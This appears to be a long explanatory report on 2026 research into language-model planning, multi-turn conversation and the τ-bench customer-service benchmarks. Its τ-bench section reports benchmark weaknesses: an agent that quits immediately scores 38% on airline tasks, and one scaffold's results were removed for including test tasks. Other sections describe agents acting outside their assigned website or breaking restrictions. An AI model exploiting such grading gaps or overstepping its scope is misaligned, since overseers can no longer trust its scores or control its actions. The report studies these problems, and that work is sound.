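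Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport under the random names, from structure alone. It never identified the other four domains. With scrambled names, it solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised (97 instead of 104) and seven fewer in the four it did not (134 instead of 141). If it had depended on recalling known puzzles, its score should have fallen more in the domains it did not recognise. It wrote much more reasoning on the scrambled tasks, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, so the original names had reduced the reasoning it needed.

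The overall lead of 11 tasks is small and depends on the choice of domains. Language models did best where a solution repeats the same pattern many times, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Rovers, which requires coordinating several vehicles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu, and it also trailed in Sokoban, Miconic and Transport. Choosing the better of the two in each domain would have solved 279 tasks, which is a good reason to use both.

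### What remains of the case for a verifier

The new results refute the general claim that language models can't plan. They also reverse the renaming result for the best model, which now does nearly as well without familiar names. The argument from computing time doesn't apply to reasoning models, because they can write tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem and only a few on an easy one. Valmeekam and colleagues already accepted part of this in 2024, when they described o1 as an approximate reasoner rather than a retriever.

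Weaker models still show the old pattern. In *EvoPlan* (2026), which used open-weight models on local machines, direct planning scored 0% on both renamed versions of Blocksworld. A search procedure built around one of those models, Qwen3-32B, raised the scores to 74% and 79%. A developer who chooses a small model to save money can't assume that Gemini's results will apply.

The argument for a separate verifier doesn't depend on whether models retrieve. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and only the validator could establish which ones. When a classical planner fails, it runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, but a language model can return a complete, confidently worded plan with an impossible step in the middle. Gemini also had only one attempt per task, so the results don't show how often it would solve the same task again, which pass^k measures.

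Another reason to keep classical planners is that they usually finish within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the comparison, needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics-processor memory to run. The comparison accepted any valid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

But a classical planner or a verifier works only with the description it receives. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and two other reasoning models on a very easy form of Sokoban, with one player, one box and one target in a straight corridor. The player only has to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the target. Accuracy still declined once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, even though GPT-5 had produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in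 a test by Corrêa and colleagues.

The difference is probably that a model has to count the squares in a drawn corridor, while a PDDL file lists every object and place by name. Giving the models a classical planner improved their results only modestly. The model still had to translate the drawing into PDDL, and if it gets the corridor's length wrong, the planner returns a plan that is correct for that length but not for the corridor in the drawing.

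A planner can also fail because of how a goal is worded. In *EvoPlan*'s household tasks, some goals use terms that don't appear in the rules for the actions. Fast Downward solved all 59 tasks whose terms matched and none of the 75 whose terms did not. People rarely state their goals in a planner's exact terms, and a language model can handle the mismatch.

Both problems would affect the airline agent rebooking the customer's trip to the Denver meeting. The airline could write its fare rules and seat limits as preconditions, and a verifier could then reject any booking on a full flight. But if the written goal covers only the flight to Denver, the verifier will accept a plan that leaves the return flight on Thursday evening, before the meeting. The person or model writing the goal therefore has to use common sense.

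### Planning while acting

The tests described so far all have the model write a complete plan and stop. An agent can look at the results of each step before choosing the next, which ought to help. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on the same tasks.

The test has 50 tasks written in plain English, 10 of them impossible. Each task has a hidden PDDL version that is used to check every action. The tasks include Blocksworld and two other standard domains, as well as assigning work to computer servers and finding hospital beds, where moving a patient leaves a dirty bed. In the offline version, the model reads the description and writes the whole plan. In the online version, it acts through tools. Some tools only show information, such as the rules or the current state, while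 others change the state. An action whose preconditions are false ends the attempt, because such an action could be unsafe in a real hospital or server room.

Acting can't be harder than planning offline in this set-up, and the proof is short. An agent can always do the following:

1. Use four looking tools to get the objects, the rules, the starting state and the goal, which together contain everything in the offline description.
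2. Work out a complete plan privately, exactly as the offline model would.
3. Carry out the plan one action at a time. Nothing else changes the world and every action has a fixed effect, so a valid plan works just as it did on paper.
4. Declare the task finished.

A plan of length $|\pi|$ takes $4 + |\pi| + 1$ tool calls. The agent may make $\max(20, 3L^*)$ calls, where $L^*$ is the length of the shortest plan. If the shortest plan has ten steps, the agent needs 15 calls to complete it and may make 30. If an agent does worse than the same model offline, the cause must lie in the model or the scaffold that presents the task to it.

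Every model did much worse as an agent. The table shows the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each model completed offline with its best prompting method and online with its best scaffold.

| Model | Whole plan in advance | Acting step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

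The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check it when unsure. They never checked it in 58% of the attempts in which they took any action. About two thirds of attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

Looking more often would have exposed many of those mistakes, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the offline models never looked either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to actions one at a time before they had a complete plan. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) offers a similar theory, in which step-by-step reasoning is greedy and takes whatever looks best now without working out what it rules out later. In the three-block example, a greedy agent puts A on B as soon as it can and then has to undo its work.

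Adding a second call to the same model to review each action did not help. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts with this critic and 67% without it. With the critic, the agent also ran out of tool calls in 15% of attempts, because each rejected proposal used one up. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not look at the state directly. The researchers recommend a separate validator that blocks impossible actions. The agent would get an error message for each blocked action, though nobody knows how often it would then recover.

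The test also ends an attempt after one impossible action, whereas most real scaffolds return an error and let the agent try again. The 40% may therefore understate what the agents could do where such errors cause no damage.

A bigger limitation is the age of the models. The researchers chose models without long reasoning because the prompting methods and scaffolds they tested were designed for such models. In the competition test, GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks, while GPT-5, a reasoning model, solved 205. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the same comparison for current reasoning models. The study closest in design, *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), also has a model act step by step in a PDDL simulator, but only on Blocksworld.

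Indirect evidence suggests that newer models behave differently. In the duplicate-booking tests, the newest models looked before acting when a search result hinted at a second record. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), GPT-6-family models controlled robots, and an extra call that split the task into subtasks beforehand took more time without improving the results. These models may already plan well enough as they go, or the robots' movements may have limited the results so that better planning could not have improved them.

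In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested some models from late 2025 both ways. GPT-5 produced a correct whole plan in 74.5% of cases and correct next actions in 77.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.1% and 77.3%. Both models did better on next actions, which appears to reverse the earlier result, but that score covers only the next one to three actions, after a history that the researchers supplied. An agent has to choose well many times in a row and continue from the results of its own earlier choices.

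Feedback did make the models less easily distracted. When Sun and colleagues added similar but irrelevant tools, GPT-5's score for whole plans fell by 22 points and its score for next actions by less than 7. They also had three older models write a plan before starting a set of tool-use tasks. The plan alone changed the scores by −1.6 to +2.9 points. Revising it after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro added another 3.4 to 5.5 points. A language model can evidently give useful criticism of another model's plan, though unlike VAL it can't guarantee that the plan is valid.

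### Recognising that a task is impossible

A controller should also notice when no plan can work. A customer may ask for a route the airline doesn't fly, or an agent may lack the tool it needs. In Blocksworld, a goal with A on B, B on C and C on A is impossible, since every block would have to rest on another.

One valid plan is enough to show that a task is possible, but showing that it is impossible takes an argument that covers every plan, or a search through every state the agent could reach. In the LLM-Modulo loop, the verifier will reject each plan for an impossible task until the loop reaches its limit. This prevents a bad action but doesn't show whether the task was impossible or merely hard.

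Early reasoning models were poor at recognizing impossible problems. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld goals impossible, and o1 correctly identified 27 of them. It gave full plans for 54 and returned empty plans without explanation for the other 19. In the version of Blocksworld with random names, it also wrongly labeled 11.5% of solvable problems impossible.

The models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised impossible tasks in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. More than half of the successes in which the model took no action came from a single task, in which a robot could never pick up a ball. The models wrongly claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. They seem to have had a strong tendency to attempt any task they received.

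Sun and colleagues tested newer models on 400 impossible tasks of four kinds. The table shows how often four of the models refused, which was the correct response.

| Reason the task is impossible | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory requirements | 78% | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| Missing information | 39% | 40% | 43% | 19% |
| Missing tool | 30% | 75% | 65% | 16% |
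| Missing image or other visual evidence | 64% | 89% | 16% | 53% |

All four models usually noticed contradictions in the text but did much worse when the task left out information they needed. When a tool or image was missing, results varied widely between models. GPT-5 refused only 40% of the tasks with missing information, one percentage point more than the much older GPT-4o, although it was nearly four times as likely to get a whole plan right. Being better at planning does not seem to make a model equally good at noticing when it can't plan.

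These figures are weaker evidence than those from the formal tests, because a language model graded the answers. A refusal rate also means little by itself, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. Testers need to mix possible and impossible tasks, then count both the possible tasks a model refuses and the impossible ones it attempts. For an airline, the table's row on missing information may be the most important, because the usual failure in this test was to assume or invent whatever was missing.

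### Failing to carry out a good plan

An agent can also have a good plan and fail to carry it out. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the GameStop shop nearest to a postcode and setting it as the home store. Experts had marked the essential stages of each task. The researchers used a model to turn these stages into short plans, corrected the plans by hand and gave them to the agents.

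Even with these human plans, gpt-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, claude-haiku-4.5 29.2% and gemini-flash-2.5 17.3%. All three are small, inexpensive models, and they worked from a text version of each page rather than an image, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. But because the agents were given human plans, a bad overall plan cannot explain their failures.

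About a third of gpt-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page. When it tried to open an address directly, the page didn't exist about a third of the time, and one action in six took place outside the website it was supposed to use. In a tenth of the failures, it repeated the same action more than three times. These are grounding errors, in which the model had the right next goal but was wrong about what was on the page or what its last click had done.

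Planning and execution overlap here. The human plans had about three steps each, such as "Go to the E-Gift card purchase page", and left the agent to work out the clicks. When the agent could not carry out a step, it could often carry out the smaller steps that a plan split it into. Some of the failures may therefore be planning failures at a finer level of detail.

Aghzal and colleagues also found that replanning once after exploring the website substantially raised the agent's success rate. The new plans resembled the human ones less, but the agent could carry out more of their steps. It had learned which buttons and pages existed, details that a person writing a plan in advance may have left out.

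Restricting the agent's choices made invalid actions much less common. When gpt-5-nano wrote its own actions, 34% were invalid, often because they referred to buttons that didn't exist. When it chose from a list of actions possible on the current page, much as SayCan chose from a fixed list of skills, only 2% were invalid. But when the model could not determine what to do, it tended to pick an arbitrary action from the list.

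## Instructions that arrive over several messages

In the planning tests, the model either received the whole task at the start or could look it up. But people who talk to an agent often leave things out and add them later. An airline customer might ask for a flight to Denver, say in the next message that it has to be on Thursday evening, and only then mention a bicycle. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse language models do when they receive the same information over several messages instead of all at once.

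### Splitting an instruction

Laban and colleagues took instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces. One of them is a school arithmetic problem about Jay, who is making snowballs. Reworded slightly, its five pieces are:

1. How soon will Jay be ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against Jay's sister.
3. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. Jay needs 60 of them.
5. Two melt every quarter of an hour.

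The answer is five hours, because melting reduces Jay's output from 20 snowballs an hour to 12. A model that answers after the fourth message will probably give three hours, and must then change that answer when it receives the message about the melting.

The first piece always states the general aim, and the others make sense in any order. A language model proposed the pieces. The researchers then gave models all the pieces at once, in order and shuffled, and discarded any instruction if the score fell below 80% of the original score. Two of the researchers checked the remaining instructions by hand.

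In most of the tasks, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. This simulated user has all the pieces but reveals at most one per message, choosing whichever fits the conversation. A question about how many snowballs Jay needs, for example, can prompt it to reveal that piece. Nobody tells the model under test that more information is coming. The test software scores each full answer the model proposes, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. Only the best answer counts, so the model gets several tries where it would normally get one.

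### Aptitude and unreliability

A model's replies vary from run to run, so Laban and colleagues repeated each conversation. If $N$ runs of one instruction produce scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ between 0 and 100, they calculate:

- **average performance**, $\bar P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i$;
- **aptitude**, $A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S)$, the score in a good run;
- **unreliability**, $U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$, the gap between a good run and a bad one.

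They then average each measure over all instructions. Their worked example, with ten pass-or-fail instructions and ten runs of each, shows that average performance can fall from 90 to 60 in different ways.

| Case | Successful runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | All ten on nine instructions, none on one | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Split, with lower aptitude | All ten on six instructions, none on four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
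| Split, with lower reliability | Six or seven on nine instructions, none on one | 60 | 90 | 90 |

In the last row, a good run of any of the nine instructions scores 100 and a bad run scores 0, so the model can still do these tasks, but not reliably.

These measures are coarse for pass-or-fail tasks. An instruction that succeeds in eight of ten runs has the same aptitude (100) and unreliability (100) as one that succeeds in two. If a model drops from ten successes to eight, its unreliability rises from 0 to 100 while its aptitude stays at 100. A rise in $U$ is therefore a poor guide to how often the model fails, so readers also need the average score.

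### The size of the drop

The experiment covered 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six tasks with about 100 instructions each. It ran every combination ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When the pieces of an instruction arrived one per message, scores fell by an average of 39%, and every model did worse on every task. The table gives the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that did best with whole instructions.

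| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Write tool calls | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solve an arithmetic problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarise documents with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

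The middle column is a control in which the model receives the same pieces as a bulleted list in a single message. Across all 15 models, scores in this setting averaged 95% of those for the whole instruction. This rules out the possibility that splitting the instruction lost important information or that the new wording made the tasks much harder.

When instructions were split over several messages, aptitude fell by about 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. More capable models were more consistent when given whole instructions, but with split instructions the strongest models were about as inconsistent as the weakest. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. This is evidence that greater capability doesn't by itself make models more reliable, at least for models of that generation.

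Splitting an instruction across just two messages made models less reliable. In a smaller experiment with 31 complex instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points when it received everything at once, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there is more than one. GPT-4o's figures suggest that it does matter, though GPT-4o-mini's unreliability stopped rising after three pieces.

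A long conversation does not cause the problem by itself. When the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, the quality of their translations did not drop. Each batch can be translated without changing the earlier translations, whereas in the snowball problem the melting changes the whole answer.

### Early guesses and old answers

Laban and colleagues searched the conversations for causes and found four patterns.

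On the programming and arithmetic tasks, models scored 31 on average when they first proposed an answer in the first fifth of the conversation's messages, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models usually answered straight away, so there was nothing to compare.

Models tended to patch their previous answer instead of starting again, and their answers grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written when the full instruction came in one message.

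In the summary task, the user supplied new documents with each message, and the summaries cited documents from the middle messages less. In summaries written after the eighth message, 20% of the citations were to documents from that message and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third.

On five of the six tasks, all except writing tool calls, models scored lower in conversations where their replies were longer. Laban and colleagues suspect that long replies contain more of the model's own assumptions, which it later confuses with what the user wanted.

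All four patterns are correlations. For example, a model may answer early on problems that look easier than they are, and it might have done badly on those anyway. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the second pattern directly. They took 2,973 finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 22 points on tool calls but fell by 13 points on programming, for an average gain of less than 3 points.

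A model's earlier replies therefore hurt in some tasks and help in others. In programming, they probably contain work worth keeping. In the tool-call task, a model may write only the newest call because the others already appear earlier in the conversation, and the scoring would then count its answer as incomplete. If so, part of the steep drop on that task comes from the scoring and would not affect a real agent, which would already have made the earlier calls.

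### Reminders, lower temperature and training

Laban and colleagues tested whether a scaffold could help by reminding the model of what the user has said, using the four pass-or-fail tasks. GPT-4o scored 93 with whole instructions and 59 with split ones. When every user message repeated all the earlier pieces, it scored 65. A final message that listed everything and said the model's earlier answers were wrong raised the score to 77, but a scaffold can't identify the last message in advance. Adding a warning to the standing instructions that the user might leave things out, and that the model could ask, raised the score by only 1 point.

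Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, made little difference when instructions were split across messages. With whole instructions, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 18 points to 3. With split instructions, unreliability was still about 30 points when both the model and the simulated user ran at 0. Some randomness remains even at 0, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. When a conversation has gone wrong, the researchers advise users to have the model combine all their requests into one instruction, which they can then paste into a new conversation.

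Training has worked much better, at least for small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model learns from example conversations to hold back or ask for a missing detail, and to answer only when it has everything.
2. The same model reads each problem in two forms, as a list in one message and as a conversation. Training adjusts its final answer in the conversation towards the one it would give from the list.

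Llama 3.1 8B's score on split arithmetic problems rose from 45% to 72%, the same as its original score when it received all the pieces together. The first stage alone raised the score only to 56%, partly because it made the model hold back too often. The other models reached 92 to 100% of their original scores on the unsplit problems. The models had no stronger model to learn from in the second stage, so they must already have been able to solve the problems. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reduced the loss, by training a model to keep a short running summary instead of rereading the whole conversation.

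### Newer models and less obliging users

Newer models still lose accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Li and colleagues found drops of 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16 points for Grok 4.5, compared with 19 points for the much older GPT-4o. They limited replies to 1,000 tokens, which may have hurt models that tend to write long replies. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

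Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a larger effect in GPT-5.2. Its average on the four pass-or-fail tasks fell from 91% to 48.5%, even though they revealed the pieces of the instructions in a logical order. They attribute much of the drop to the simulated user, which rarely objects when the model guesses wrong, so the model may treat the next message as approval of its guess. A real customer who wanted to fly on Thursday would probably object to a Wednesday flight.

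Liu and colleagues also argue that bigger models can't solve the problem, because no model can recover information the user has not given. This applies in the middle of a conversation but not at the last message of this test, when the user has given everything. Their own remedy depends on having that complete information. They had a language model rewrite the conversation as one complete request before passing it on, which raised GPT-5.2's average to 72.6%. An agent's scaffold could do the same before any action that matters, though the rewriting model can make mistakes too.

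Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones because real users change their minds, misunderstand terms and give up. But in the human conversations that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) examined, people also repeated 39% of their requirements, and repetition helped GPT-4o somewhat. The 39% drop in simulated conversations could therefore be too high or too low for real users. The same uncertainty applies to tests of customer-service agents that use simulated users. With real patients' questions, in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75 on a patient's first question to 59 on the next, although follow-up questions may be harder.

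### When the agent has tools

In the split-instruction test, the model writes programs and tool calls but can't run them, so it never sees the consequences of a wrong guess. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that performance still dropped when models could retrieve documents, partly because splitting a question changes which documents the search returns.

Programming agents, which can do much more, show the opposite result. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 recent models 61 tasks in real software projects. The agents completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received every requirement at the start, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported faults. All 12 models did better with staged requirements, including GPT-6 Astra, which went from 59% to 69%.

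The comparison is imperfect because each stage requires a usable addition to the software, whereas the first snowball message can't be answered. Each new request also gives the agent another session to work and test. Still, the result shows that receiving requirements gradually can help an agent that can run its own work and concentrate on one request at a time.

These agents still had trouble recovering from mistakes. When a stage failed its checks and the user reported a fault, the agent got everything working within two further attempts only 15.4% of the time. Of the features that had worked at one stage, 11.4% failed a later check.

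### Asking before guessing

The simplest way to avoid a wrong guess is to ask. Models tend to answer instead, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this to training that mainly teaches them to answer questions, not to judge when a question needs clarifying. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 simulated office tasks that lacked important information, and had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, they had on average already taken 43 to 50% of their actions.

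Telling a model to ask more often does not ensure that it asks useful questions at the right time. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to obtain the missing detail. Their training method gives a model one reward for asking only when a request is ambiguous and another for asking questions whose answers make the correct solution more likely.

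The strongest recent models can ask good questions when their instructions require it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. An agent first asks a simulated client as many questions as it chooses, then writes the software without further contact. A copy of the agent with the same information is also tested on what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra answered 87.5% of those test questions correctly, and its software passed every test in 67% of the tasks. Across nine models, those that understood the client better also delivered more working software (a correlation of 0.89), but this may only be because better models are better at both. GPT-6 Astra had also helped to prepare the tasks, which could have favoured it.

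*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four scaffolds on 48 tasks, with the goal, background information or restrictions made vague or left out. How often the agents asked for clarification varied more between scaffolds than between models.

The effect also depended on which part of the instructions was unclear or missing. When it was the goal, agents' task completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions, in some cases because they had stopped to ask. When it was the restrictions, agents completed nearly as many tasks as with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points. Agents had never been told about some of these restrictions, so not every violation reflects poor judgement.

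Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by taking each run in which an agent asked a question and substituting the same agent's results on the fully specified task. By this estimate, asking would have let agents finish much of the work they left undone but would have prevented few of the violations. An agent has an obvious reason to ask when its instructions don't specify what to produce, but it may not ask about a restriction that was never mentioned. So an airline that forbids its agent to open other passengers' records has to put that rule in the standing instructions or have the scaffold block the action.

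## Customer-service agents: the τ-bench tests

An airline's agent has to ask for missing details, follow the company's rules and change the right booking, all in one conversation. The best-known test of this combination is τ-bench (tau, for "tool-agent-user"), released in June 2024 by Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. The original version has 50 tasks for an invented airline and 115 for an invented online shop. Later versions add a phone company and a bank.

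### From greeting to refund

In each task, a language model plays the customer and follows private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent has a written company policy and tools that read or change the company's database. The task's author also writes an answer key listing the actions a correct agent would take, which determines what the database should contain at the end.

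A typical airline task goes like this:

1. The customer greets the agent and asks to change a flight. The agent can't see the customer's instructions, so it doesn't know what else they would accept.
2. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, booked at 6 p.m. on 14 May 2024. In the test, the time is now 3 p.m. on 15 May.
3. The agent applies the policy. It can't change a basic economy ticket, but it can cancel one within 24 hours of booking, and only 21 hours have passed. It offers to cancel the ticket and book a new flight.
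4. The customer decides to cancel and not to rebook.
5. The agent calls the cancellation tool. The reservation's status in the database changes to "cancelled", and the fare goes back to the original form of payment.
6. The conversation ends, and a program compares the database with the one that the answer key would produce.

The agent passes even if it looked up the reservation twice or worded its offer clumsily. It fails if it changed the ticket as the customer first asked, or if it announced a cancellation without calling the tool. In some tasks, the program also searches the agent's messages for information the customer needed.

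Rabanser and colleagues, who use τ-bench for their own measures of reliability, like this check because it always scores the same outcome the same way. Like the plan validator VAL, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how the conversation sounded. But the final database doesn't show everything that matters. The agent would also have passed if it had cancelled the ticket in step 3 without asking and the customer happened to want it cancelled.

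### Succeeding every time

τ-bench made pass^k a common way to score agents. For a set of $M$ tasks, testers average it over the tasks. If the agent's chance of solving task $i$ is $p_i$, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^k$$

Two agents can both average 75% over four tasks but differ in reliability. A consistent agent solves the same three tasks every time and never solves the fourth, while an erratic agent solves each task three times in four.

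| Measure | Consistent agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 75% | 75% |
| pass^2 | 75% | 56% |
| pass^4 | 75% | 32% |
| pass^8 | 75% | 10% |

The consistent agent's pass^4 is $(1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75$, while the erratic agent's is $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$. One round of tests is enough to find the task the consistent agent can't do, so staff can take over that task, as with the infant bookings.

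Nobody knows $p_i$ exactly, so testers run each task $n$ times, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the successes $c_i$. The estimate for that task is

$$\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs, and the numerator is the number of those choices that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%.

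The simpler method of raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 32% here, but it overestimates pass^4 on average. For example, if an agent succeeds half the time and a tester runs it once, the observed rate is either 0 or 1, and so is its fourth power. Over many such tests, the simpler method averages 50%, while the true pass^4 is about 6%.

### Rising scores on the older tasks

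When τ-bench came out, an agent using GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, averaged over the two businesses, and its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. The best 2025 models on Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard reached 56%. In December 2025, the leaderboard's maintainers removed the results of one scaffold because its worked examples included tasks from the test.

τ²-bench (2025) added the phone company, where the customer has to act as well. An agent may need to talk someone through switching on mobile data, for example. Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes how a program builds these tasks from small actions that it can check, so that nobody has to write each one by hand.

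By 2026, leading models routinely passed more than 80% of the airline, shop and phone tasks on a first attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. The airline tasks are no longer much help in identifying the best model. OpenRouter still runs them continuously for its *τ²-Bench* page, but to compare the companies that host a model rather than the models themselves. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1, a model about a year old, led with 80.0%.

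These scores come from typed conversations. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in 2026, also includes phone calls in which the simulated customer may have an accent, interrupt the agent or call from a noisy café. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31 to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26 to 38% in realistic conditions, while text agents using reasoning models completed about 85%. Many calls failed at the start because the agent misheard a letter in a name or email address and could not confirm who was calling.

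### Errors in the answer key

Part of the rise in scores came from corrections to the test. According to the Princeton page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answers, contradictions with the policy or ambiguous descriptions. On the remaining 26 tasks, the best agent listed in *τ-bench (airline, clean)* scores 83.1%.

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every task in both businesses. In one airline task, the answer key had the agent send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allowed this only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking. In a shop task, it had the agent exchange an item for an identical one, which the policy forbade. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop.

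They also found that the customer's instructions weren't detailed enough in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. In one, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one. Real customers say such things, and a good agent asks which card they mean. But the simulated customer's instructions don't specify the card, so the result depends on luck.

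Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers, added the missing details and ran three models on both versions.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks without any change to the model. An airline choosing from these models by the original scores would have picked the wrong one. Better grading explains only part of the increase, because customers with fuller instructions are also easier to serve. Sierra has since corrected many of the older tasks in τ³-bench, so scores from 2024 or 2025 are not directly comparable with those from late 2026.

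An agent can also pass some tasks without doing anything. When a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that quits immediately scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. Half of the 26 entries on Princeton's original airline leaderboard score less than 38%.

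The problem is worse for pass^k, because an agent that does nothing is perfectly consistent. It scores 38% for every $k$, so at pass^4 it would beat the erratic agent, which solves each task three times in four. A pass^k score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a do-nothing agent on the same tasks.

### Checking before changing the database

Cuadron and colleagues also looked at which mistakes made agents fail. They compared each run with a correct one and counted the extra and missing actions. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing database change cut the odds of success by 96%, and each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. Database changes made up only 14 to 18% of all steps.

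This difference comes partly from the test's design, because a program that grades the final database will nearly always detect an extra cancellation but can't detect an extra lookup. Still, the difference also applies to customers, who lose nothing when the agent reads a booking twice.

The researchers therefore built a safeguard that acts mainly before the agent changes the database. A second model call describes the planned change in plain words and asks the customer to confirm it, and the scaffold reminds the agent of the relevant rules. The safeguard also shortens the conversation history. On the corrected airline tasks, it raised Qwen3's score from 58.5% to 78.2% and GPT-5's from 78.9% to 82.0%. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose by 8 points on the airline tasks but fell by about 1 point on the shop tasks.

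The weakest model improved the most, which suggests developers can make an agent somewhat more reliable without using a better model. But a simulated customer answered the requests for confirmation. A real person who has to approve several changes may stop reading them, and a customer can't catch a mistake in applying a policy they have never seen.

### A bank with 698 documents

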